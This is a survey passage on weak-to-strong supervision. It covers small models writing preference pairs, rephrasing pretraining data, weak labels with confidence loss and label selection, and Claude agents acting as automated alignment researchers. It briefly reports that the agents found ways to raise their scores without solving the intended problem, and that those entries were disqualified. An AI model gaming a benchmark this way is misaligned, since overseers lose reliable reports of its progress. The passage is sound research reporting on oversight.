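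The full-scale experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an 8B model already trained to follow instructions. Its developers had built preference data for the next training stage by collecting responses from models of up to 72B parameters and having GPT-4o score them. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts but replaced the responses. A small model wrote every preferred response, and the next smaller model in its family wrote the rejected one.

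| Writer of the preferred response, with its own average | Writer of the rejected response, with its own average | Student's average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 45.8 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B, 34.3 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B, 55.5 | Llama 3.2 1B, 38.7 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B, 57.5 | Qwen 2.5 1.5B, 45.8 | 63.4 |
| Large models, chosen by GPT-4o | Large models, scored lower by GPT-4o | 63.0 |

The student's average over the eleven benchmarks was 57.2 before this training. The best small-model pairs matched the original data, though writing their responses took only about 6% of the compute. Using them also saved roughly $10,000 in GPT-4o scoring. Results were similar for a second student, OLMo-2-7B-SFT, which reached 55.0 with the small-model pairs and 54.8 with its developers' own data.

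The best pair isn't quite a case of weak supervision, because Qwen 2.5 3B had a slightly higher average than the student and scored 63.1% on MATH, about twice the student's 31.2%. The first two rows are better evidence of weak supervision. The 1.5B model's average was 11.4 points below the student's, but it helped improve the student by 2.1 points. On GSM-8K, the student went from 76.0% to 81.5% after training on responses from Llama 3.2 3B, which scored 75.7%.

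A stricter test trained Llama 3.1 8B with its own responses as the preferred ones and a 3B model's as the rejected ones, so the training data contained no answers better than the 8B model could already write. Its average score rose by only 0.4 points. Reversing the pairs lowered the average by 0.7 points, so it mattered which response was preferred.

Always labelling the larger model's response as the better one worked well. These labels agreed with GPT-4o's on 80.5% of pairs, and having GPT-4o relabel all the pairs lowered the student's average from 63.4 to 62.9.

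To see how large the difference in quality needs to be, Geng and colleagues made datasets from all 21 pairs of Qwen 2.5 models between 0.5B and 72B. Gains grew with the difference until it reached about 0.55 on GPT-4o's five-point scale, then levelled off. The quality of the preferred response also mattered, but raising it beyond the student's own level added little.

Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. In both, a 72B model wrote the preferred responses, and a 14B or 32B model wrote the rejected ones. Even the rejected responses were better than the student's own. DPO made both kinds of response less likely, and Geng and colleagues suspect that this taught the student to avoid good behaviour.

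It is uncertain how far these gains generalise. Tülu-3-8B-SFT had already learned from human and GPT-4o responses, so the preference pairs may partly have brought out abilities that this training had left unused. The mixed results in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* are another reason for caution.

### Why two poor supervisors can point the right way

Geng and colleagues proved a version of the effect for logistic regression, a simple classifier. Each example is a point $x$ in $d$ dimensions with random, normally distributed coordinates, and its true label depends on which side of a plane it falls. A model is a direction $\theta$, and its accuracy depends only on $\alpha$, the cosine of the angle between $\theta$ and the true direction $\theta^*$. The model is always right when $\alpha = 1$ and right half the time when $\alpha = 0$.

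The student learns to prefer the label $y_c$ from a better supervisor to the label $y_r$ from a worse one. For a single example the update is proportional to $(y_c - y_r)\,x$. If the supervisors agree, it is zero, so the student learns only from their disagreements, and in those the better supervisor is right more often. Averaged over all examples, the update is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_c - y_r)\,x\big] = \frac{\hat\theta_c - \hat\theta_r}{\sqrt{2\pi}},$$

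where the hats mean that each direction has length 1. The part of this update that points towards the truth is proportional to $\alpha_c - \alpha_r$. It is positive whenever one supervisor is better than the other, however poor both are.

The rest of the update comes from the supervisors' errors. Write $e$ for the part of a model's direction that is perpendicular to the truth, and let the subscript 0 mark the student. Training can improve the student if

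$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) \;>\; \alpha_0\,\langle e_0,\; e_c - e_r\rangle.$$

The left side is the useful signal, and the right side measures how much the update reinforces mistakes the student already makes. For a student with 86% accuracy ($\alpha_0 = 0.9$) and supervisors with 67% and 56% ($\alpha_c = 0.5$, $\alpha_r = 0.2$), the left side is 0.057. If the models' errors are unrelated, the right side is equally likely to be positive or negative, and its size is typically about 0.05 in 100 dimensions and 0.005 in 10,000. So with enough dimensions, two supervisors far worse than the student will almost always improve it.

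The guarantee holds only for a limited amount of training, after which the supervisors' errors start to accumulate in the student. It also requires those errors to be mostly unrelated to the student's, which is doubtful for language models trained on much the same text. If the better supervisor shares more of the student's mistakes than the worse one does, training on the pairs will strengthen those mistakes.

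### Using the difference while writing

The contrast between two weak models can also improve the text itself. *Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2026) introduces ConG, which compares a small model before and after preference training. Anything that became more likely during that training is probably something it rewarded. At each step of writing, ConG gives a candidate token $t$ the score

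$$(1-\alpha)\log\frac{\pi_{\text{after}}(t)}{\pi_{\text{before}}(t)} + \alpha \log \pi_{\text{after}}(t),$$

where $\alpha$ is now a setting between 0 and 1. At $\alpha = 1$ this is ordinary sampling from the trained model. Lower values put more weight on what changed. Apart from a constant, the ratio is the reward that DPO assigns implicitly, so choosing tokens this way favours responses with a high reward without a separate reward model.

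If the original model gives token A a probability of 0.5 and token B a probability of 0.1, and the trained model gives them 0.4 and 0.3, then preference training has made B three times as likely and A slightly less likely. With $\alpha = 0.3$, A scores −0.43 and B scores 0.41. If these are the only candidates, B's chance of selection rises from 43% under the trained model to 70%. The method first discards tokens that are very unlikely under the trained model, because a token that went from one in a million to one in ten thousand would otherwise get a very large boost.

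Training the student takes two stages. It first imitates the responses written this way. It then writes its own response to each prompt, and DPO trains it to prefer the small model's response to its own. The experiments used 3B models to train Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3 8B. The scores below average the results on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, two chat benchmarks:

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
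|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 26.5 |
| Imitate the 3B model from before preference training | 23.4 | 14.1 |
| Imitate the 3B model from after preference training | 35.9 | 27.2 |
| Imitate the contrastive responses | 48.0 | 36.7 |
| Imitate the contrastive responses, then DPO | 52.7 | 41.6 |

Ordinary imitation of the trained 3B model barely raised Qwen's score, while contrastive responses from the same model raised it by almost 13 points. The contrastive responses also did less harm elsewhere, with the full method lowering Qwen's GSM-8K score by 0.2 points, compared with 5.2 for ordinary imitation.

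The 3B supervisor wasn't clearly weaker than the student at this task, though. After ordinary DPO, Qwen2.5 3B scored 37.8 on the same benchmarks, while the 7B student scored 35.2 before training. The student was larger and had more knowledge, but it hadn't had the same preference training. ConG may therefore work mainly by passing on preferences that the small model had already learned, and the small model still needs preference data to learn them.

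A 7B supervisor improved a 7B student much more than a 1.5B supervisor did. ConG also needs to run two versions of the small model for every token it generates and doesn't yet work well with common methods of speeding up generation, which reduces the savings from using a small model.

### Rewording text that already exists

Rewording existing text is easier for a small model than writing new content. Chan and colleagues tested this with mathematics questions. Models of different strengths either reworded existing questions or invented new ones, and Llama 3.1 70B always wrote the answers. The reworded questions were about equally useful regardless of which model wrote them. New questions from Llama 2 7B, the weakest model, lowered the student model's accuracy by about 15% compared with new questions from the other models.

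Small models that write pretraining data also mainly reword existing text. *BeyondWeb* (2025), from the data company DatologyAI, contrasts this with having a large model write textbooks or stories from scratch, which limits the data to what that model knows. A rephraser takes its facts from a web page and rewrites them as, say, a set of questions and answers or a clearer explanation. In DatologyAI's experiments, models trained on simple summaries of web pages did about as well as models trained on Cosmopedia, a large dataset that a much bigger model had written from scratch.

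Several groups have varied the rephraser's size. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) compared three Llama 3 models by training about 200 student models on mixtures of text they generated and ordinary web text. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used Gemma 3 models with 270M to 27B parameters as rephrasers and trained students with 500M to 6.2B.

| Study | Effect of a larger rephraser |
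|---|---|
| *BeyondWeb* | 8B only marginally better than 3B |
| *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* | 8B better than 3B; 70B no better than 8B, and worse on rephrased high-quality text |
| *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* | Gains level off at about 1B |

The three studies disagree on where the gains stop, perhaps because they used different models, prompts and source text, but in all of them the gains stop early. DatologyAI also found that a rephraser's general quality didn't predict the quality of its data. The company sells data curation, so it has an interest in showing that its methods matter more than expensive models, but the other two studies had similar results.

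The Gemma 3 experiments are the clearest test of weak supervision, because their largest student had about six times as many parameters as the 1B rephraser. Larger students did better overall, but the rephraser's size had much the same effect on all of them. This suggests that a bigger student doesn't need a bigger rephraser, at least up to 6.2B. The result also contradicts an earlier project, REWIRE, which claimed that successful rephrasing requires larger models. For most prompts, the 12B rephraser had no consistent advantage, whether the source text was good or poor.

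Writing synthetic data takes considerably less compute with a 1B model than with a 27B model. Training the 6.2B student on 21 billion tokens takes about $7.8 \times 10^{20}$ operations, by the usual estimate of six per parameter per token. Half of those tokens were synthetic. Generating them with the 27B model takes about 73% as much compute as the training, compared with less than 3% for the 1B model. These figures leave out the compute for reading the source pages.

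In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026), synthetic text written by Llama 3.1 8B helped 1.5B students more than 300M ones. In a separate experiment on a small set of documents, 3B and 8B models both improved when trained on text reworded by a model of their own size. A student can therefore gain from seeing the same facts in other words, even if the rephraser has no knowledge the student lacks.

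### A weaker model that designs the data

A weaker model can also decide what the training data should contain. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, describes such an experiment from the Anthropic Fellows Program. Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve the behaviour of an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a stronger model. Sonnet 5 is not small by ordinary standards, and it was only slightly weaker than the checkpoint, scoring 156 against 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale.

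Sonnet 5 worked as an automated researcher. It created a training dataset, saw how the checkpoint behaved after training on it, and tried again, but it could not change the training method. The aim was to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour at once, including deception, sycophancy and giving in to jailbreaks. Petri, an automated audit, tested for them by putting the checkpoint in invented conversations. Chen and colleagues rejected any dataset that made one of the ten much worse, made the checkpoint refuse more harmless requests, or made it more aware of being tested.

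After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best dataset brought the checkpoint to an alignment score of 65%. The released Opus 4.8, which went through Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The best dataset had only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public datasets.

Chen and colleagues compare this with the roughly 300,000 preference pairs in Tülu 3, but the starting points were very different. The Opus checkpoint had already had some supervised alignment training, so a small dataset may have been enough to bring out behaviour it had partly learned. The 65% probably overstates the gain somewhat, because it is the best of many attempts on the audit that Sonnet 5 was trying to improve. The researchers didn't test whether the improvement would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

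The audit also gave Sonnet 5 a source of correction that many weak supervisors lack. It measured the effect of each dataset, so a bad idea led to only one failed attempt, much as the answer key made the 9B model's wrong solutions harmless. Chen and colleagues limit their conclusions to failures that benchmarks or audits can measure.

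## Training a large model on a small model's labels

A small model can also supervise a larger one with labels alone, without providing worked solutions or pairs of responses to compare. The larger model usually becomes more accurate than its supervisor, but it closes anywhere from almost none to nearly all of the gap between the supervisor's accuracy and the accuracy it would reach if trained on correct labels.

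### OpenAI's founding experiments

Burns and colleagues used base models from the GPT-4 family, meaning models after pretraining but before any fine-tuning. The largest took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. The researchers paired small supervisors with large students on three kinds of task:

- 22 public language datasets, on subjects such as science, sentiment and ethics. The researchers turned each example into a yes-or-no question, such as whether a given answer is correct. The weak labels were probabilities, such as a 70% chance of yes.
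- Chess puzzles, in which the model reads the moves of a game so far and writes the best next move.
- Preference data from ChatGPT's training, in which the model predicts which of two responses people preferred. The student here is itself a reward model.

The outcome depended heavily on the task:

| Task | Performance gap recovered (PGR) | With a larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Language datasets, median | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors; often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rises |
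| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors; can exceed 0.4 when the two models are close in size | Falls |
| ChatGPT preferences | About 0.1; almost never above 0.2 | No clear gain |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every pairing. On chess, though, larger students gained little from very weak labels while the strong ceiling kept rising. Pretraining had included many chess games, so the base models could already solve some of the puzzles. Some students with much weaker supervisors solved fewer puzzles than the same model did without fine-tuning, even though their PGR was positive.

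Training for too long also hurt the student's accuracy. When the gap between the models was large, accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the data, because the student had begun to learn the supervisor's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping at the peak would have raised PGR by about 0.15. Finding the peak requires true labels, so this isn't a usable method, but the result suggested that students needed some way to avoid learning their supervisors' errors.

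### Letting the student disagree

Burns and colleagues added such protection with an auxiliary confidence loss, which trains the student partly on its own current predictions. Let $f(x)$ be the student's probability that the answer to question $x$ is yes, and $f_w(x)$ the supervisor's. The student minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{conf}} = \mathrm{CE}\big(f(x),\; (1-\alpha)\,f_w(x) + \alpha\,\hat f_t(x)\big),$$

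where $\hat f_t(x)$ is 1 if $f(x)$ is above a threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. CE is the cross-entropy, which is smallest when the student's prediction equals the target on the right. The weight $\alpha$ sets how much the student's own verdict counts.

Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.8. Ordinary training pulls the student's probability towards 0.3. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and a threshold of 0.5, the target is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 1 = 0.65$, so the student becomes less confident but still answers "yes". With $\alpha = 0.75$, the target is 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident.

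The researchers raised $\alpha$ from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students, and to 0.5 for the others, over the first fifth of training. Once $\alpha$ passes 0.5, the target always assigns the higher probability to the answer the student already predicts, whatever the weak label. For the largest students this happens about 13% of the way through training. The weak labels probably have most of their effect before then, by teaching the student what the task is, although they continue to affect how confident the student becomes.

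The threshold adds a little outside information. Burns and colleagues set it so that the student answered yes to exactly half of each batch, because they had balanced the datasets to have equal numbers of yes and no answers. This usually made little difference but helped a lot in a few cases. It is practical only for tasks with a small number of possible answers.

With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8. GPT-4 trained on labels from a GPT-2-level supervisor came close to GPT-3.5's level. The extra gain from stopping training at the best moment shrank from about 0.15 to 0.05, which is consistent with the student copying fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. But the loss slightly hurt smaller students, and it could lower accuracy when the two models were close in size.

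### Smaller steps and better preparation

On chess puzzles, weak labels worked only when the two models were close in size, so Burns and colleagues used a different method, bootstrapping. The small model labels puzzles for a slightly larger one, which labels new puzzles for a larger one still, and so on up to the student. With two intermediate models, accuracy kept rising with the student's size instead of levelling off. In preliminary tests, bootstrapping produced only small improvements on the language tasks and none on preferences.

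The researchers suspected that a base model doesn't clearly represent which of two responses people prefer. They first trained the student to predict the text of the ChatGPT conversations, including good and bad responses, without showing it which ones people preferred. This raised PGR by 0.1 to 0.2, even when the ceiling model received the same preparation. Also stopping training at the best possible point brought PGR to between 0.3 and 0.4. But some of the responses came from people or stronger models, so the student may have learned something from the text that its supervisor couldn't teach it.

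No remedy worked on all three tasks. Several standard ones (stronger weight decay, dropout, small low-rank updates and a loss designed for noisy labels) did no better than ordinary fine-tuning.

### Differences from human supervision

Burns and colleagues call the two main weaknesses of their analogy "imitation saliency" (future models may copy human errors more easily) and "pretraining leakage" (today's models were trained on text by people who could do the tasks). They add that nobody knows how future models will be built, and that those models may generalise differently.

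"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" tested the leakage problem with images. AlexNet, an early image classifier, labelled photographs for students built on DINO models, which had learned from images without any labels. AlexNet classified 56.6% of the test photographs correctly. The stronger student reached 64.2%, against a ceiling of 74.9%, for a PGR of 0.42, and a weaker student had a PGR of 0.58. Weak labels can therefore bring out abilities that a model never saw anyone demonstrate. However, each student was only a simple classifier on top of a frozen network, which is very different from fine-tuning a language model to do expert work.

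The researchers also proposed checks they didn't carry out. One was to have schoolchildren supervise a strong model, to see whether human errors behave like a small model's. Another was to train a policy against a reward model that had learned from weak labels.

### A replication with open models

OpenAI's models were private, so other groups couldn't repeat the experiments exactly. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried the same method with Qwen1.5 0.5B supervising Llama 3 8B on 25 datasets, most of them OpenAI's. On four datasets, every model was nearly perfect, which left no gap to close. PGR was positive on the other 21.

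The confidence loss did less well. It beat ordinary training on 16 of the 21 datasets, which would be unlikely by luck alone, but it tended to fall behind by more on the other five than it gained on the 16. Two statistical tests that account for the size of the differences gave p-values of 0.135 and 0.079, so the average benefit may be zero. This is consistent with OpenAI's result. By EleutherAI's rough estimate, OpenAI's models of about these sizes also gained little from the loss, and only much larger students improved a lot.

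EleutherAI also tried training a fresh copy of the student on the first student's predictions. In other experiments, it fitted simple classifiers to the student's internal activations and used them to drop suspicious weak labels or replace all the labels. None of these methods helped consistently. EleutherAI suggests that ordinary training on weak labels may already bring out nearly everything the student knows about these tasks, in which case most of the remaining gap to the ceiling would come from what a model learns only from the true labels.

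The results varied so much between datasets that EleutherAI recommends checking any weakly supervised model against a more reliable source of answers. This check is easy for someone who uses a small supervisor to save money, but difficult for anyone who has no stronger one.

### Weak preference labels and the policies they train

The poor result on ChatGPT preferences seems discouraging for small reward models. But Tao and Li (2024), in *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment*, reported that preference labels from a model with only 125 million parameters can train a policy as well as human labels can. Their procedure has four steps:

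1. Train the small model, OPT-125M, with DPO on conversations where people have marked the better of two responses.
2. Have it label new pairs. The better response is the one whose probability rose more during that training, relative to the model's starting point.
3. Fine-tune a larger policy on the responses that the small model preferred, then train it with DPO on the labelled pairs.
4. Train a second copy of the policy in the same way, but with human labels for the same pairs.

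The larger policies had 1.3B to 13B parameters. A reference judge scored responses from the policies trained on weak labels about as high as responses from those trained on human labels, or higher. Results were similar for three other 7B models and for a summarisation task. GPT-4 compared responses to 100 prompts and chose the weak-label policy and the human-label policy about equally often. That is too few prompts to rule out a moderate advantage for either policy.

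The weak labels agreed with the human labels on only 60.6% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected by chance. On pairs where the two labels differed, the judge scored the weak supervisor's choice higher 44.3% of the time. Over the whole dataset, the human labels therefore agreed with the judge only about 4.5 percentage points more often than the weak labels did. Many of the disputed pairs were close calls. When GPT-4 judged the disputed pairs ten times each, its verdicts were much less consistent than on pairs where the weak and human labels agreed.

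Much of the improvement also had little to do with which response the labels favoured. Tao and Li trained a 1.3B policy on different parts of the weak data:

| Weak labels used | Agreement with people | Judge's score | Gain over the untrained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 60.6% | 4.84 | 2.61 |
| Only those that match the human label | 100% | 4.78 | 2.56 |
| Only those that contradict it | 0% | 4.01 | 1.79 |

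Labels that always contradicted people's choices still produced more than two-thirds of the full gain. The fine-tuning in step 3 probably explains most of this. Even the responses that people had rejected scored 4.23 on average, while the untrained model scored about 2.2, so the model would have improved by imitating almost any response in the dataset.

Tao and Li's results don't conflict with OpenAI's, although Tao and Li present them as a challenge to OpenAI's conclusions. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI measured how well a large reward model learned to predict human choices. They didn't train a policy with it, but wrote that it would be interesting to test how well weak reward models can align policies. Tao and Li trained policies, on data where better labels could improve the results only slightly. A student can therefore recover a tenth of the gap in predicting preferences while a policy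 trained on equally poor labels does as well as one trained on human labels.

The disagreement is over how much accuracy on human preferences matters. Tao and Li call it a questionable measure because the preferences are so noisy. Raychev and colleagues' results are another reason to distrust it, since their more accurate judges often trained worse policies. But with DPO on a fixed set of responses, the policy can't exploit new mistakes by the supervisor, so the experiment doesn't show that a 125M reward model could safely guide reinforcement learning for a 13B policy.

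In Tao and Li's experiments, policies trained on labels from OPT-125M, a 1.3B model and an 8B model performed nearly equally well, and OPT-125M's labels sometimes worked better than GPT-4's. The three smaller supervisors had been trained on human preferences from the same dataset, while GPT-4 was given only written instructions. This suggests that a supervisor's training on the task can matter more than its size, but it doesn't show that a 125M model without that training would be useful.

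### Choosing which labels to trust

Discarding a supervisor's wrong labels before training would keep the larger model from learning them, but they are hard to find. Burns and colleagues kept only the 5% to 20% of labels the supervisor was most confident about. This helped when around 60% of the labels were right, but not when 70% to 80% were. Later methods train a separate model to pick out the good labels, which requires true labels from another dataset.

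#### Asking whether the student already knows

*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* trains a classifier to predict when the student will answer correctly, using the student's answers to questions from another dataset and the true labels for those questions. On the new task, the student trains on its own answer if the classifier gives at least an 80% chance that it is correct. Otherwise, the student trains on the weak label, adjusted slightly towards the labels of similar questions.

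The table gives the PGR for a 14B Qwen student with two supervisors. SciQ contains science questions, while BoolQ and CosmosQA test reading comprehension.

| Supervisor | Training method | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 | Confidence loss | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 | Selective labels | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Qwen 1.8B | Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
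| Qwen 1.8B | Confidence loss | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Qwen 1.8B | Selective labels | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

With GPT-2 as supervisor, the student trained with the confidence loss was less accurate than GPT-2 itself on BoolQ. Selective labels did best in every column, though most of the gap on BoolQ remained. Without the classifier, the CosmosQA result with the 1.8B supervisor fell to 0.21, the same as with ordinary fine-tuning, so almost all of the improvement on that task came from the classifier's selection of when to use the student's own answers.

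The true labels can come from a fairly different dataset. The student's accuracy on SciQ and BoolQ changed by less than a percentage point across three sources of true labels, including a dataset of commonsense puzzles.

#### Reading the supervisor's internal state

In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) instead look for signs of error in the supervisor. They train a small network on a dataset with true labels to estimate the probability that the supervisor's answer is right. The network's input is the numbers in the supervisor's last layer as it finishes the answer, which summarise the question and the answer. They then apply the network to a new dataset without true labels and keep only the weak labels it rates most likely to be right.

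For multiple-choice questions, the network was trained on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and used on five other benchmarks. The table shows average accuracy on those five. The columns for random, trusted and true labels show results from training on the same number of examples.

| Supervisor and its accuracy | Student | Before training | Random weak labels | Trusted weak labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
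| OLMo2 1B, 43.1 | OLMo2 7B | 65.1 | 69.3 | 73.7 | 73.8 |
| OLMo2 1B, 43.1 | OLMo2 13B | 73.8 | 74.7 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 52.6 | Qwen3 8B | 77.3 | 83.8 | 84.9 | 85.2 |
| Qwen3 0.6B, 52.6 | Qwen3 14B | 79.4 | 86.0 | 87.1 | 87.0 |

Trusted labels worked almost as well as true ones because the network kept few wrong labels. With the Qwen3 supervisor, 98% of those it kept were correct. The student had few errors to overcome, so the success came more from finding good labels than from learning from bad ones. The kept examples also tended to be easier, which could have limited what the student learned but did no visible harm on these tests.

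PGR can mislead when the untrained student is already far better than its supervisor. The 13B student had a PGR of 0.83 with random weak labels, but it would have scored 0.81 without any training. Uzunoğlu and colleagues instead measure improvement over the untrained student. By their measure, random weak labels gave only 12% of the improvement that true labels did, while trusted weak labels gave 96%.

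Selection mattered less in mathematics. Only 69% of the selected labels were correct on the hard training problems. A Qwen3 8B student, trained by reinforcement learning on labels from a 1.7B supervisor, improved from 18.9% to 26.6% with selected labels, 26.0% with randomly chosen weak labels and 27.4% with true labels. Almost any labels seem to have been enough, and the weak labels may have contributed little to the improvement, since Shao and colleagues had found that a Qwen mathematics model improved even with random rewards.

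The trust network works on a new dataset only if the format stays the same. It carried over from one multiple-choice test to another, but did worse when Uzunoğlu and colleagues moved it from multiple choice to chess. Both selection methods therefore need true labels for a task fairly similar to the target. Someone who wants to save on labelling will often have these, but someone supervising a system on work that no person can check would have them only for easier work.

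### Methods found by Claude agents

In April 2026, Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* that nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, working as automated researchers, had reached a much higher PGR than human researchers had. The supervisor was Qwen1.5 0.5B and the student was the Qwen3 4B base model. The main task was to predict which of two chat responses people preferred, the kind of task on which OpenAI's student models had done worst.

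Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods, including training on the supervisor's most confident labels. Their best PGR was 0.23. The agents then worked for five days, a combined 800 hours, and cost about $18,000. Each agent had its own workspace and a vague starting direction, and the agents shared findings and code. They could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked. The agents' best method reached a PGR of 0.97, close to the strong ceiling.

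The comparison with the researchers is uneven because the agents spent far more time on the problem and could invent methods, while the researchers tuned existing ones. Unlimited scoring also favours methods that happen to suit the test questions, and Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their test set in effect became a validation set, which is data used to choose between methods. The agents also found ways to raise their scores without solving the intended problem. According to Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, the team detected and disqualified those entries.

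New tasks give a better idea of how good the methods are. The team applied two of the agents' methods to judging solutions to mathematics and coding problems, changing only their settings. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, where the researchers' tuning had achieved about half as much. The other method reached 0.75 on mathematics but made the results on code worse. It relied heavily on the student's untrained judgement, which was much poorer for code.

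A trial on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training systems and chat data, produced a 0.5-point improvement, which is within the noise. Anthropic's summary describes the method in this trial as the agents' most effective, but the full report identifies it as a posterior-label method with a PGR of 0.78 on the original task, so the trial did not test the method that scored 0.97.

#### The posterior-label method

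This method treats each weak label as evidence about the right answer and weighs it against the student's own opinion. For a pair of responses A and B, it works as follows:

1. Ask the base model, before any training, which response is better. Use several differently worded prompts and both orders of the responses, and record how strongly the model leans each time.
2. Combine these answers into a starting probability $p$ that A is better.
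3. Estimate how reliable the supervisor is on this particular pair. The estimate uses the supervisor's confidence, the strength and consistency of the base model's answers, and whether the two models agree.
4. Combine $p$ with the weak label to get a new probability that A is better. This is the posterior label.
5. Fine-tune the student on the posterior labels.
6. Estimate the supervisor's reliability again, now using the trained student's predictions, and recompute the labels. The method goes through this cycle of training and relabelling twice.

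Step 4 uses Bayes' rule. Let $u$ be the probability that the supervisor picks A when A really is better, and $v$ the probability that it picks A when B is better. If the supervisor picked A, the new probability is

$$P(\text{A is better}) = \frac{p\,u}{p\,u + (1-p)\,v}.$$

Suppose the base model gives A only a 20% chance, but the supervisor picked A. If the supervisor is unreliable on such pairs, with $u = 0.6$ and $v = 0.4$, the probability of A rises to 27%, and the label still favours B. If the supervisor is reliable, with $u = 0.9$ and $v = 0.1$, the probability rises to 69%, and the label favours A. When $u$ and $v$ are equal, the weak label carries no information and the probability stays at $p$.

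The method has no true labels, so it estimates $u$ and $v$ by finding the values that make the supervisor's labels most probable, given the base model's predictions. If the base model is confidently wrong about some kind of response, the method can treat the supervisor's correct labels as errors and override them.

The trial on Sonnet 4 failed because the base model's preference between A and B was too weak to correct many labels in Anthropic's data. Wen and colleagues had asked the model to answer with only a single letter, and they suspect that letting it reason first would have worked better.

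#### Weak labels or the student's own knowledge

The posterior-label method can take nearly all its information from either the supervisor or the student, and a PGR of 0.78 doesn't measure how much came from each. The same doubt applies to the confidence loss and to selective labels, which also train the student partly on its own answers.

One of the agents' other methods, with a PGR of 0.93, relies more on the student itself. It first searches the student's internal activations for a direction that separates better responses from worse ones. This search uses no labels, but requires opposite answers when the two responses swap places. The method then uses the weak labels to determine which end of the direction means "better", to help decide which examples to emphasise, and as targets for one round of training. The final stage uses no labels and rewards the student for being confident and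 consistent.

But the student's knowledge wasn't enough by itself. Wen and colleagues had also tried using an elaborate prompt without training the student, and eliciting answers without supervision. Most of these simpler approaches reached a PGR of only around 0.2. Another of the agents' methods reached 0.68 using little except the weak labels. It trained the student first on the half of the labels the supervisor was most confident about, then more gently on all of them. Either the weak labels hold more information than ordinary training extracts, or repeated scoring inflated this result too.

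The source of the improvement matters for judging how well a method will carry over to other tasks, though it may not matter to someone who only wants an accurate student. A method that depends on the student's existing knowledge should do poorly where that knowledge is limited, as happened on code. An experimenter could measure this dependence directly by randomly shuffling some of the weak labels and repeating the training. If PGR barely fell, most of the improvement would be coming from the student's own knowledge.

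## Why a student can do better than its supervisor

A student that reproduced its supervisor's labels exactly would make all the same mistakes. To do better, it has to learn what the labels get right without copying all of their errors. Theorists have proved that this can happen for several reasons, using models far simpler than language models.

### Errors the student can't represent

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) studies tasks where a model predicts a number, such as an essay's score. The student is a pretrained network with frozen weights, and training adjusts only a final linear layer. The possible settings of that layer determine which functions the student can represent.

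They measure the distance between two functions by the average squared difference between their predictions, $D(f,g) = \mathbb{E}[(f(x)-g(x))^2]$. Write $f^*$ for the true answers, $f_w$ for the supervisor and $f_s$ for the student after training on weak labels. Then

$$D(f_s, f^*) \;\le\; D(f_w, f^*) - D(f_s, f_w).$$

The last term is the misfit, the squared distance that remains between student and supervisor after training. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by at least this amount. The result rests on four assumptions:

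- The loss is squared error.
- The student's functions form a convex set, meaning that the average of any two of them is also in the set. This holds for a linear layer.
- The true answers are among the functions the student can represent.
- Training finds the function in the set that is closest to the supervisor.

The proof treats each function as a point in space, with the student's functions forming a flat plane. The truth lies on the plane and the supervisor lies above it. Training moves the student to the nearest point on the plane, directly below the supervisor. The lines from that point to the supervisor and to the truth meet at a right angle, so by Pythagoras' theorem the supervisor's squared error is the misfit plus the student's squared error. If the student's functions fill a convex region with edges, the angle can be wider than a right angle, and the equation becomes the inequality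 above.

Suppose two supervisors each have a squared error of 5. For the first, 4 of that lies in directions the student can't represent, so the student doesn't inherit it and ends with an error of 1. For the second, only 1 lies in those directions, so the student ends with an error of 4. The first supervisor is much more useful to this student, even though both are equally accurate.

Measuring misfit doesn't require true labels, since it compares only the student's predictions with the supervisor's. Charikar and colleagues found that misfit closely matched the actual improvement in networks that predicted molecular properties, essay scores and ratings in French reviews. The match also held in small synthetic tests where they added a nonlinear function after the last layer, which breaks the convexity assumption.

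They then used the bound to choose among eight supervisors, picking the one with the smallest difference between its error and the misfit. On two of three molecular datasets, this picked the supervisor whose student had the lowest true error. That supervisor was also the widest network both times, so choosing the widest would have worked too. On the third dataset, the rule picked a supervisor whose student had an error of 5.00, compared with 4.78 for the widest supervisor's student and 3.84 for the best student. The rule also requires true labels to measure the supervisor's true error.

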